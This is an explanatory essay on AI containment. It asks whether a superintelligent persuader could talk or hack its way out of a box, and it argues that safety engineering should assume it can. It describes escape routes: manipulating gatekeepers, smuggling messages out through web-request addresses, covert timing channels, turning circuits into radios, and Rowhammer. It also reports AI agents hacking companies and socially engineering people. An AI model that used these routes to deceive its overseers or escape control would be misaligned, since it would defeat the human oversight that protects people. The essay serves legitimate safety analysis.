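# Whether a superintelligent persuader could also escape containment, and why safety engineering should assume it can

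## What it means for a persuasive AI to escape a box

AI containment, or boxing, means running an AI in an isolated computing environment that limits what it can affect and whom it can reach. In the simplest version, the computer has no internet connection and the AI can communicate only by text with a gatekeeper, a person who has the power to release it. The appeal is that even an AI with bad aims should do no harm as long as it stays inside. LessWrong's reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists two challenges: stopping the AI from acting on the world directly, and stopping it from persuading someone to let it out.

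The worry that an AI could talk its way out of containment goes back at least to 2002, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a short dialogue on his website. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in "sealed hardware", with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less clever than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI would simply convince the programmers to release it, however strong the box, because "humans are not secure". The first speaker still thinks a person can always just say no. Yudkowsky offered people who held this view a chat game in which he played the AI and they played the gatekeeper.

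In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, he recalled that the game came about because people kept proposing the same thing to him. He also broadened his usual reply slightly, saying that a superintelligence would persuade its keepers to release it unless it did something even more creative. So the idea that an AI might talk its way out and the idea that it might escape some other way were both present from early on, but people have often argued about them as if they were one.

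### Superintelligence and the control problem

Yudkowsky's dialogue uses the term "transhuman AI", but most writers now say superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, explicitly including "social skills" as well as wisdom and scientific creativity. It can be made of anything and need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they manage tasks that no individual could, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A more recent essay, *The Problem*, describes artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military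 ones. Nobody has yet built a system that meets either definition.

A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at nearly everything, including social skills, so it is far better both at persuasion and at finding flaws in computer systems. But an AI could be a persuader, meaning that it can change what people believe or do by communicating with them (honestly or not), without being a superintelligence. It might be brilliant in conversation but only mediocre at computer security. We can't tell from the definitions alone whether such a persuader could get out of a box.

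Containment is one proposed answer to the control problem, which is how to build an AI that is more capable than its makers but still does what they intend and does not harm them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated this as a new case of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) wants an employee (the agent) to carry out the employer's wishes, but the employee may have different goals. Here the developer is the principal and the AI is the agent. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, notes that developers cannot solve the control problem just by watching how the AI behaves, because a sufficiently capable AI might behave well only while someone is checking.

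An interviewee told the Harvard Gazette that nobody can yet guarantee that a model will always act in line with human preferences (*When AI goes rogue*, August 2026). The interviewee was referring to existing models, which fall well short of Bostrom's definition.

### Limiting what an AI can do, and shaping what it wants

Bostrom divided the possible safety measures into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Fencing a yard to keep a dog in is capability control, while making the dog not want to leave is motivation selection.

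*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists boxing as one of several methods of capability control. Developers could also make the AI depend on a reward that humans control (incentives), run it on inferior hardware or give it inferior data (stunting), or set tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Grace's summary adds that developers might combine tripwires with "honey pots", baits that tempt a badly behaved AI into giving itself away.

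The companion summary *Superintelligence 14* describes the methods of motivation selection, which are more varied. Programmers might write the desired values or rules directly into the AI, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They might instead specify a procedure by which the AI works out what people value, which Bostrom called indirect normativity. They could also start with a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, and make it smarter. The last method, "domesticity", gives the AI goals that concern only a small part of the world, so that it has little reason to interfere with the rest.

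Bostrom's example of domesticity is the oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions. Oracles show that the two families can overlap. A developer could make an oracle by boxing an ambitious AI and letting out only its answers, or by building an AI that wants only to answer. The developer could also do both, confining an AI that does not want to escape.

Still, the distinction matters if an AI might escape, because a box protects people only while the AI is inside it, whereas the AI keeps its motives after it gets out. Bostrom argued in his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015) that we should therefore aim for an AI that would be safe even if it escaped, because it shared human values.

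An AI sealed in a box with no communication at all would benefit nobody. Alfonseca and colleagues consider this case, with the AI alone in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A useful box needs a channel for communication. According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry on a reference site that covers AI safety, the central difficulty is finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to be worth having. Some boxing proposals therefore restrict the information as well as the hardware. One from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, cited by Alfonseca and colleagues, would allow the AI to answer only yes or no.

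### Escape through people and escape through the machine

An AI escapes through people when someone it has persuaded, tricked or recruited helps it get out. People already do something similar to each other, as when a stranger phones an employee, claims to work for the IT department and asks for a password. Bostrom used this example in his talk and said that some employee was surely falling for it as he spoke. The caller doesn't need to know much about computers. Security specialists call the technique social engineering, and it works even against machines with no network connection, because people carry things in and out.

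An AI could escape with the help of someone other than its gatekeeper. Yudkowsky pointed out that where security is lax, it could get out by persuading a night janitor who has a cellphone. The janitor has no authority to release the AI, but the phone connects to the outside world, and the AI may need only that connection.

An AI escapes through the machine when it exploits a flaw in software, hardware or configuration, with no human help. A human hacker does the same when he reads a company's files, without speaking to anyone, because nobody installed last month's security update. Bostrom observed that human hackers find such bugs all the time, so he was not confident that a superintelligence would fail to find one in its own box. He also suggested that an AI might shuffle electrical signals around its circuits to produce radio waves, and communicate that way. This would use the hardware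 in a way its designers never intended, and unplugging the network cable would not prevent it.

Some escapes would combine persuasion with technical work. The AI could give its gatekeeper the plans for an impressive new device, which the gatekeeper's colleagues then build. The device does what the AI promised, but it also does something else that the AI planned and nobody noticed. Bostrom described another version, in which the AI pretends to malfunction so that its programmers will inspect its internals and read what it has prepared for them.

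Yudkowsky gave a more modest example, in which the gatekeeper agrees to an "input-only" internet connection that can send GET commands, the ordinary requests a web browser sends to fetch a page. The address in a GET request can contain text the sender chooses, so the AI could use it to send messages out. The gatekeeper has then opened the box without meaning to, by agreeing to something that sounds harmless.

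In these cases a person carries out a plan that depends on the AI's expertise. A persuader with no hacking skill might instead convince a skilled system administrator to work out how to copy it to an outside server. All of these count as escapes through people because they require a person's help, even though the final step is technical. They also make persuasion and hacking harder to separate, since an AI can sometimes rely on a person for the skill it lacks.

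### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a superintelligence "would just talk its way out" are usually asserting more than one thing at once.

One claim is that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. This is a claim about how far words can move human minds. Yudkowsky stated a very strong form of it, that such an AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". A weaker version would be that the AI could win over most people given enough time, or that it could always find one susceptible person among a large staff.

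Whether an AI that can persuade people could also escape depends on the building, the staff rules and the AI's other skills, as well as on anyone's state of mind. A gatekeeper who wants to release the AI may still lack the keys. Yudkowsky's game deliberately removes this difficulty by giving a single gatekeeper both the power and the authority to release the AI. He suggested variants for others to try, including a committee whose members must all agree, and a gatekeeper who is physically able to free the AI but has no permission to. A real laboratory could adopt similar arrangements, and showing that each person in them can be persuaded would not settle whether the arrangements would hold. Persuading people also doesn't show that the AI could escape through the computer it runs on if persuasion failed.

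The last claim is that designers should treat an AI able to manipulate people as able to escape, whether or not anyone has shown that it can. This is called the conservative assumption here. It is a design rule rather than a prediction, like the rule that shooters should treat every gun as loaded, which doesn't imply that every gun is.

Yudkowsky proposed a related but stricter rule in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). Under this test, designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something terrible, they should treat that as a bug and fix it now. An AI that passed would also be safe outside its box, since escaping takes far less power than omnipotence. Yudkowsky argued that guesses about what an advanced AI cannot find out or do should not be "load-bearing" parts of the case for its safety. He thought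 designers should not build an AI that would search for a way around their security, even if they strongly expect it to find nothing.

He connected the test with research on corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. His scheme still includes the Faraday cage as a second line of defence in case the AI's design is wrong.

An engineer can accept the conservative assumption while doubting everything else. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected to the idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The science writer Brian Clegg, whose review Grace quotes, liked the book but was not convinced that containing a superintelligent AI would be impossible. He suggested that people could, if necessary, shut down the power station that supplies it. The engineer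 may share both doubts, thinking that no AI could talk her into anything she had firmly decided against, and that the locks would hold even if it persuaded a colleague. She can still refuse to approve a system that is safe only if she is right about both. She only has to concede that she might be wrong and that the consequences would be very bad.

Someone could reject the rule as a waste of effort if they were confident enough in the containment, or if they believed the AI in question could do little damage outside it. The disagreement would then be about how much to rely on a judgement that may be mistaken, and how much effort the extra precaution requires.

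For the same reason, the different claims depend on different kinds of evidence. An experiment in which an AI changes people's minds is evidence about persuasion, but it doesn't show whether any of those people could have opened a box. An AI that escapes through a software bug shows that one particular box was faulty, and it may not have persuaded anyone. A long run of failed escapes would be encouraging evidence about the boxes and AIs involved, but a designer couldn't infer from it how a more capable AI would fare in the same box.

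## Arguments that skill at persuasion brings the means of escape, and arguments against

Suppose an AI is far better than any human at changing people's minds, and nobody has tested its other abilities. People who think it could escape containment have mostly relied on four arguments, each of which has met objections. These arguments concern only whether such an AI could escape, not whether designers should assume that it can.

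### A person who can open the box

The simplest argument is that an AI can escape without any technical skill if it can talk to someone who has the power to release it and persuade them to do so. Bostrom reasoned this way in remarks relayed by Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015). He argued that people are not secure systems, so an AI might find ways to trick its gatekeepers, and he did not expect a box to hold a superintelligence even for a short time.

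The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt must be about the premises. An AI that can change most people's views on a tax proposal may still be unable to get a trained employee to do the one thing her employer has told her never to do. Experiments on persuasion usually measure something closer to the first ability.

The AI's chance of escape also depends on how the laboratory divides the authority to release it. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of persuading any given member of staff, and each person decides independently. If any one of five people can release it, its chance of getting out is about 97%. If all five have to agree, its chance is about 3%. But colleagues talk to each other, and the AI could use the first person it persuaded to help persuade the rest, so 3% is probably too low.

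Another objection is that a person can always refuse. Yudkowsky returned to it in a dialogue written as a quiz show, which he drafted in 2024 for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and later released separately. Soberskeptic, a contestant who doubts most claims about superintelligence, says that humans are stubborn and can decide in advance not to believe anything the AI wants them to believe. Oldhand, a contestant who knows computer security, answers that the AI could use that stubbornness. It could steer the conversation so that the listener proudly concludes that he can't be fooled and can therefore safely keep talking to it for as long as he likes.

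This is a good reply to anyone who thinks stubbornness guarantees safety. However, it assumes the AI understands its listener in great detail. A superintelligence might, but an AI that merely outperforms the best human persuaders may not. The listener in the example also hasn't opened anything yet.

A persuader could talk people out of using an off switch, even one that the machine could not disable. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book, proposed an off switch for any computer or robot that might try to preserve itself. On receiving a signal, a device buried inside the machine would cut the power or set off a small grenade. He thought the machine would certainly be unable to prevent this. He may be right about the machine, but a person would still have to decide to send the signal.

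### Minds and computers as systems to steer

If nobody is able to let the AI out, it has to escape by hacking the system that contains it. Some people expect a very persuasive AI to be good at hacking too, because they think both skills draw on a single ability.

Computers and people both change state depending on what they take in. A hacker looks for an input that will put a computer into a state its designers never intended, such as running her program instead of theirs. She works out how the system behaves inside, thinks of inputs that might have the effect she wants, and tries them, often on her own copy of the software. A persuader similarly looks for words that will put a listener into a chosen state, such as being willing to unlock a door. If an AI could simulate a person accurately enough, it could try thousands of messages on the simulation and send only the one that worked best.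 Oldhand makes a similar suggestion, that a superintelligence would study a brain the way a security expert studies software.

If an AI does persuade people this way, its success with them is evidence that it could do the same to machines. But it might persuade them in some other way. It might know a great many facts and never lose patience, or have learned from human writing what tends to sound convincing. Neither would help it much in finding a flaw in an operating system. Plenty of successful con artists can't program, so humans can clearly have one skill without the other.

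Bostrom and his critics agree that an AI's abilities might be similarly uneven. *Superintelligence 8* notes that he thought different AIs might have very different skill profiles. Davis nevertheless accused him of treating intelligence as a single quantity, and thought his predictions of rapid progress depended on doing so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, defended Bostrom the following year. Its *Davis on AI capability and motivation* says that the single quantity was only a simplification, and that Bostrom had said one could instead represent ability as a surface in a many-dimensional space.

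MIRI also quoted Bostrom's point that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, because it might only have special-purpose programs for solving the kinds of puzzles found in intelligence tests. A very high score on a persuasion test would leave us similarly unsure what an AI could do outside the test.

AI may also acquire the two skills at different times. An AI learning to hack finds out at once whether an attack has worked, and it can restore the target and try again as often as needed. Human listeners respond slowly and remember failed attempts. Human persuaders may also be harder to beat than human hackers, because persuading other people has helped humans survive and reproduce for a very long time, whereas finding software bugs has not.

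If so, AI would probably become good at hacking first, and an AI that had surpassed the best human persuaders would probably be an excellent hacker too. That is a reason to infer hacking skill from persuasive skill, even if they are separate abilities. But this order is still a guess, and comparing actual AI models is a better way to find out whether the two skills improve together.

#### The limits of prediction

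A different objection is that even an extremely intelligent AI might be unable to predict people well enough to control them. Heninger and Johnson argue this from chaos theory in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023). In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

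Intelligence has trouble overcoming this. If the error in a prediction doubles every day, for example, it grows by a factor of about a thousand in ten days. A forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely therefore gains only ten more days of useful prediction, and one who measures them a million times more precisely gains only twenty. Quantum uncertainty also limits how precise the measurements can be.

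Heninger and Johnson point out that individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though they don't always. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, and infer that a superintelligence might find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

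Several readers replied in the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that getting what you want doesn't require long-range prediction. An expert pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute, so she keeps it in parts of the table where she can control it. Another reader observed that people manipulate each other all the time without being able to predict each other in detail.

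These replies seem strong in the case of a boxed AI. It can adjust each message to the gatekeeper's last answer, and it needs the gatekeeper to act only once. Chaos would be a bigger obstacle to an AI that had to keep someone loyal for months, particularly if it lost contact with them. One commenter who otherwise defended the role of chaos suggested that a nature retreat might be enough to free a person from the AI's influence.

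The objection also weakens the comparison between minds and computers. Engineers design digital computers so that small disturbances die out and the same input reliably gives the same result. If brains amplify disturbances that computers suppress, a method that depends on exact prediction might work much better on machines, and an AI that was good at hacking might be a poor persuader. An AI that had proven persuasive would already have shown that it could cope with brains, the harder case.

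### Trading one skill for another

Even if persuasion and hacking are separate abilities, an AI that has one might be able to get the other. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's account of six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world:

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
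| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, getting people to act as it wishes |
| Hacking | Escaping human control, stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom counts social manipulation and hacking among the superpowers an AI could use to escape human control. By his definition, an AI has a superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI that could out-argue any individual might still fall well short of that in social manipulation. But it could escape without a superpower, since it only has to get past the people and machines in one building.

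Bostrom thought an AI could use some skills to gain others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the same chapter, quotes his remark that a system able to improve its own intelligence has all other intellectual abilities within "indirect reach".

A persuader would have to take a longer route, such as talking AI researchers into improving it, or raising money to hire people with the skills it lacks. This could work well, but at first the AI could get only what humans can supply, a limit that self-improvement doesn't have. If no human hacker can break into the box, hiring one won't help, though persuading a staff member who has a key might.

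A boxed AI also has to reach people before it can recruit them. If it can talk only to its gatekeeper, its first recruit must be the gatekeeper or someone the gatekeeper contacts for it, so the argument still depends on the premise that the AI can persuade one particular person. The argument is much stronger for an AI that already talks to millions of users, because such an AI can look for the few who are both willing and useful.

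AI agents have already used both hacking and persuasion against outsiders. In an anniversary post about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that agents began hacking other companies in July 2026 and that agents in a similar incident at Anthropic socially engineered people. But an AI with both skills didn't necessarily use one to gain the other.

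#### Intelligence and power

Davis doubted that abilities convert into power as easily as Bostrom supposed. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and us to that between a human and a mouse, but it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not control what mice do.

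He also objected to the idea that a machine becomes superintelligent just by running faster. Speed only saves time, because a slower machine can produce the same results if someone is willing to wait.

MIRI answered that an AI doesn't need to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage. Humans have one over chimpanzees even though we cannot do many things. Speed is also a large advantage. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years' worth of thinking in an hour. At that speed, if a gatekeeper took one minute to type a reply, the AI could do nearly two years' worth of planning before it had to respond.

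Thinking time isn't always an AI's main constraint, though. MIRI conceded that if a scientific breakthrough required a particle accelerator, building the accelerator might delay the AI more than thinking would. Similarly, a fast persuader might spend those two years considering every possible reply, but it would still have to wait for the gatekeeper to type one, and it might learn more from that one reply than from all its planning.

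*The Problem* argues that there is no reason for AI to stop at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that human performance is not a natural limit. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a Go program can train on millions of games against itself, each with a definite winner.

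Davis's objection is strongest against the assumption that more intelligence automatically means more power of every kind. It is weaker evidence that any particular box would hold, because an AI could be as limited in the wider world as he expected and still persuade one person to let it out.

Davis also argued, more hopefully, that a master manipulator would need to understand human morality well, because people distrust anyone who seems completely amoral. He could not see why it would be technically difficult to get an AI with that understanding to behave morally. MIRI replied that understanding a stranger's motives doesn't give you those motives. The example of con artists seems to support this, because they know well what honest people expect and use it to deceive them.

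#### How societies respond to manipulators

An attack that works once on software will usually work again on any unpatched copy, but people notice that someone has tricked them, warn each other and change the rules. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined an AI that gained control of trillions of dollars by trading shares. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance, and that people would have to buy shares in person and sign the papers.

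History gives some support to both sides. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon won control of powerful states even though many rivals tried to stop them. An AI might do something similar through human allies, and it could back several at once and drop those who made no progress. But these men rose during crises they had not created alone, and most people with similar ambitions fail.

Societies might be able to adapt to an AI that was already free, but that ability offers less protection against the escape itself. A society needs time to notice a manipulator and respond, while a boxed AI might need only one success that nobody notices. Adaptation would help if the AI's early attempts failed and its keepers recognised them, since the laboratory could then retrain its staff or cut off the conversation. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI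 would succeed in overthrowing humanity, but someone could share that doubt and still expect the AI to get out of its box.

### Barriers that clever people have already broken

The remaining argument starts from the fact that people have often misjudged what is secure. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the host asks whether a superintelligence could do various things that sound absurd. Soberskeptic keeps saying no, and the host keeps revealing that humans, or in one case nature, have already done something similar.

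Human researchers have read a device's secret encryption key by pointing a video camera at a power light, which suggests that a superintelligence could too. They recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 phone by filming the power light on a pair of speakers that shared a USB hub with the phone while it charged.

The attack works because a processor's power draw varies slightly with the calculation it is doing, which depends on the key. These variations make the light flicker faintly. An ordinary video records only 60 frames a second, too slow to catch the flicker, but the camera scans each frame line by line. If the light fills the frame, each line captures its brightness at a slightly different moment, so the camera can take far more than 60 measurements a second. The phone must keep using the key for about an hour.

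Researchers have shown that even on a computer with no wireless chip, USB ports, speakers or lights, a program can send radio signals on cellphone frequencies by accessing memory in certain patterns. This is a working precedent for Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might turn its own circuits into a radio. In another technique, called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells change. This can defeat even a mathematical proof that the program never writes to those neighbouring cells, if the proof assumes that the hardware behaves normally.

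Yudkowsky's intended lesson is that failing to think of a way around a barrier is poor evidence that there isn't one. Humans found these attacks, so a superintelligence would presumably find more. He does not conclude that anything is possible, though. Oldhand says that even a superintelligence could not travel much faster than light, and the host agrees.

This seems right as a warning against overconfidence, but it is hard to use to estimate how likely an escape is. The dialogue collects attacks that worked. To know how often apparently secure barriers fail, we would also need to count the barriers that skilled people tried and failed to breach. Even Oldhand gives a superintelligence only a 10% chance of reading the key from a randomly chosen device with a power light.

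The attacks also needed outside help, which persuasion could provide. Someone had to aim the camera, and the radio signals were useful only because a hacked phone nearby could receive them. A sealed AI might have to persuade someone to bring in a receiver, unless a suitable one was already there.

But the argument applies to any AI with enough technical skill, whether or not it is persuasive. Specialists discovered these attacks, and an AI that could charm anyone but knew little about hardware would not have found them. The argument therefore makes escape through the machine more plausible for a superintelligence, but it supports a persuader's chances only if the persuader is also technically capable or can recruit someone who is.

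AI agents have begun to break through barriers themselves, as they did when they hacked other companies in July 2026. In December, after eight technology companies and the US government urged a rapid switch to quantum-resistant encryption, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197*, an issue of his newsletter, that AI would crack things in ways nobody had anticipated. He wrote that anyone with a list of the only things AI will do is starting from a bad premise.

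### What correlation does to the odds

None of these arguments establishes how likely an escape is, but invented numbers can show what would follow if persuasion and hacking did go together. Suppose a new, untested AI is kept in a particular box. There is a 20% chance that it is persuasive enough to escape through people, a 20% chance that it is a good enough hacker to escape through the machine, and a 15% chance that it is both.

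In a hypothetical group of 100 such AIs, 20 could talk their way out, 20 could hack their way out, and 15 of these could do both. If a test shows that one of the AIs can talk its way out, the chance that it can also hack its way out is 15 in 20, or 75%. Because 15 AIs are in both groups, the number with at least one way out is 20 + 20 − 15 = 25, so an untested AI has a 25% chance of being able to escape.

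Now suppose the two abilities are independent. A fifth of all the AIs can hack, so a fifth of the twenty persuaders can too, and only four AIs are in both groups. Learning that an AI is a great persuader leaves its chance of being able to hack at 20%, but 36 of the 100 AIs now have at least one way out.

| How the abilities are related | AIs in 100 with both | Chance that a proven persuader can also hack | Chance that at least one way works |
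|---|---|---|---|
| Never found together | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Independent | 4 | 20% | 36% |
| Strongly correlated | 15 | 75% | 25% |
| Always found together | 20 | 100% | 20% |

When the two abilities are correlated, the same AIs tend to have both. Each ability is then better evidence of the other, but more of the AIs that can hack could have talked their way out anyway. Hacking adds only five AIs to the twenty that could already escape by persuasion if the correlation is strong, compared with sixteen if the abilities are independent.

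If persuasion and hacking are really one ability, a proven persuader is therefore more likely to be able to hack, but an untested AI is less likely to be able to escape at all. This holds only if the 20% figures stay fixed, and some of the other arguments are reasons to change them. If an AI can recruit people with the skills it lacks, or if boxes have more flaws than their designers realise, its chances of escape go up whether or not the abilities are correlated.

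The difference would matter to a laboratory that found that its AI was dangerously persuasive and responded by removing everyone who could release it. The AI would still have a 20% chance of being able to hack its way out if the two abilities were independent, but a 75% chance if they were strongly correlated. In the second case, removing the gatekeepers would achieve much less than the laboratory hoped. Correlation could also be reassuring, because if tests reliably showed that an AI could not persuade its way out, and it wasn't hiding its ability, its chance of being able to hack would fall to five in eighty, or about 6%.

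The laboratory might instead build a box that the AI could leave only by getting past both a person and a technical barrier. If its chance of beating each one is still 20%, its chance of getting out is 4% if the two defences fail independently and 15% if their failures are strongly correlated. In the correlated case, a designer who assumed independence and multiplied the two figures would underestimate the risk by almost a factor of four.

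## What mathematical proofs say about containment

Those estimates are only as reliable as the invented numbers they use. A mathematical proof could do better by showing either that a particular box must hold or that no box can. Researchers have attempted both. Their results concern whether an AI could escape, not whether designers should assume it can, and they apply much more to escape through the machine than to escape through people.

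### The undecidability theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence with certainty, even in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which the mathematician Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. The problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

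Turing showed that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If one could, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so the procedure would be wrong about that program in either case.

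Alfonseca and colleagues define a similar procedure for harm, called Harm(R, D). R is a program and D is its input, which for a superintelligence might describe the state of the whole world. Harm(R, D) must always finish, returning TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), uses this answer to block harmful programs and let all others run.

The proof shows that anyone who had Harm could also solve the halting problem:

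1. Take any program T and input I, and suppose we want to know whether T stops on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then runs a routine called HarmHumans.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the second routine and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and harms nobody.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. TRUE means that T stops, and FALSE means that T runs forever.
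5. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So no version of Harm is right about every program.

The proof extends a result about programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input and has at least one operation that harms people. It concludes that containment is "incomputable".

The proof applies even to simple programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that there is no such number. Anyone can understand every line of the program, but they can't certify that the safe will stay shut without proving the conjecture.

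### What the theorem leaves open

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. It shows that no single procedure can judge every program correctly, but someone might still judge a particular program correctly. A program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and engineers have proved useful properties of much more complicated ones. A developer who wants to run one specific AI needs a proof about that AI, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a proof.

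A laboratory could also run only programs that come with a checked proof of safety, and accept that it will turn away some harmless ones. This would not meet the definition of containment used by Alfonseca and colleagues, which requires the control strategy to stop a superintelligence when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. A real laboratory doesn't have to meet the second condition. How practical this is depends on how much useful work the approved programs can do.

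Pérez-Acle makes this trade-off precise. If the rule is that a program must never open the safe, an automatic checker can catch every violation by running the program and waiting. But no amount of waiting proves that a program will never break the rule, and every reliable method of certifying safe programs misses some of them. The checker can still be useful if it approves everything it must approve and nothing forbidden, and he works out when that is possible. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superintelligence, which could write an adversarial program on purpose.

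Real computers also have limited memory, unlike the machines in the theorem. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so a program that runs for more than 2ᵐ steps with no new input must return to an earlier state and repeat. In principle, a checker could run the program until it stops or repeats a state. But even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters, allow roughly 10⁹⁰ states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

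A time limit makes the problem more manageable. If programs may run for only an hour, the checker can run each one for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. The laboratory might as well run the program in a sealed environment and block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

Blocking an action doesn't require predicting it. A computer with no network connection can't send data over a network, whether or not anyone foresaw that its program would try. Most boxes are supposed to work this way, and the theorem has little bearing on them. If an AI had a single operation called HarmHumans, its designers could delete that operation.

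A persuader is harder to block because it does harm with ordinary sentences, which it prints with the same operation it uses for helpful answers. Removing that operation would make the AI useless, so the designers have to go back to predicting how its words will affect readers. This is difficult less because of the halting problem than because nobody has a precise account of which sentences would persuade which people.

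Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, as they have for train scheduling. They replied that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the whole world as its input, and that it would need these features to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. They may be right that verifying such a system is hopeless in practice, but their theorem doesn't show it. Engineers already verify individual programs written in general-purpose languages.

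There are reasons to distrust boxing even if the proof is in doubt. Yampolskiy also thinks boxing is unlikely to work, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, accepts that the theorem rules out perfect containment but recommends formal verification, monitoring and safeguards with a small error rate. These measures are reasonable whether or not the theorem applies to the AI in question.

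### Leaks that nobody designed

A box has to control information as well as actions. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, describes a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The confinement problem is how to be sure that the program won't pass the data on.

The program could leak the data by writing it to a file or by hiding it in legitimate output, such as the customer's bill. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, a path that nobody intended to carry information. For example, the program might alternate between heavy and light use of a shared computer. Another program on the same machine could detect the changes in speed and read them as ones and zeros.

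Even a slow covert channel might be enough for an AI to send an accomplice a short, persuasive message. At one bit per second, a program can send about 450 characters in an hour. Such a channel would be a poor way for the AI itself to leave, because copying out an AI that takes up 10 gigabytes would take more than 2,500 years at that rate.

Engineers can close a covert channel once they know about it, for instance by giving each program a fixed share of the processor regardless of need. Proving that there are no others is much harder. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. No checker can confirm every program that obeys this rule, or every program that breaks it. His observer sees only what the program publishes and has no clock, so a leak through timing would not count as a violation.

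Proofs about software have a similar gap. They describe a mathematical model of a computer, in which memory holds whatever the program last wrote there and each instruction has only its specified effect. A real chip also draws power, gives off radiation and has components that disturb each other, and the attacks in Yudkowsky's dialogue exploited these physical effects.

The proofs are still correct, but they apply to a computer slightly simpler than the real one. Engineers can add a newly discovered effect to the model or redesign the hardware to prevent it, but they can't allow for an effect that nobody has thought of.

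### What AI has proved about real software

Software has become much easier to verify. In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what a program should do and a proof that the program meets it, and a computer checks the proof. This used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

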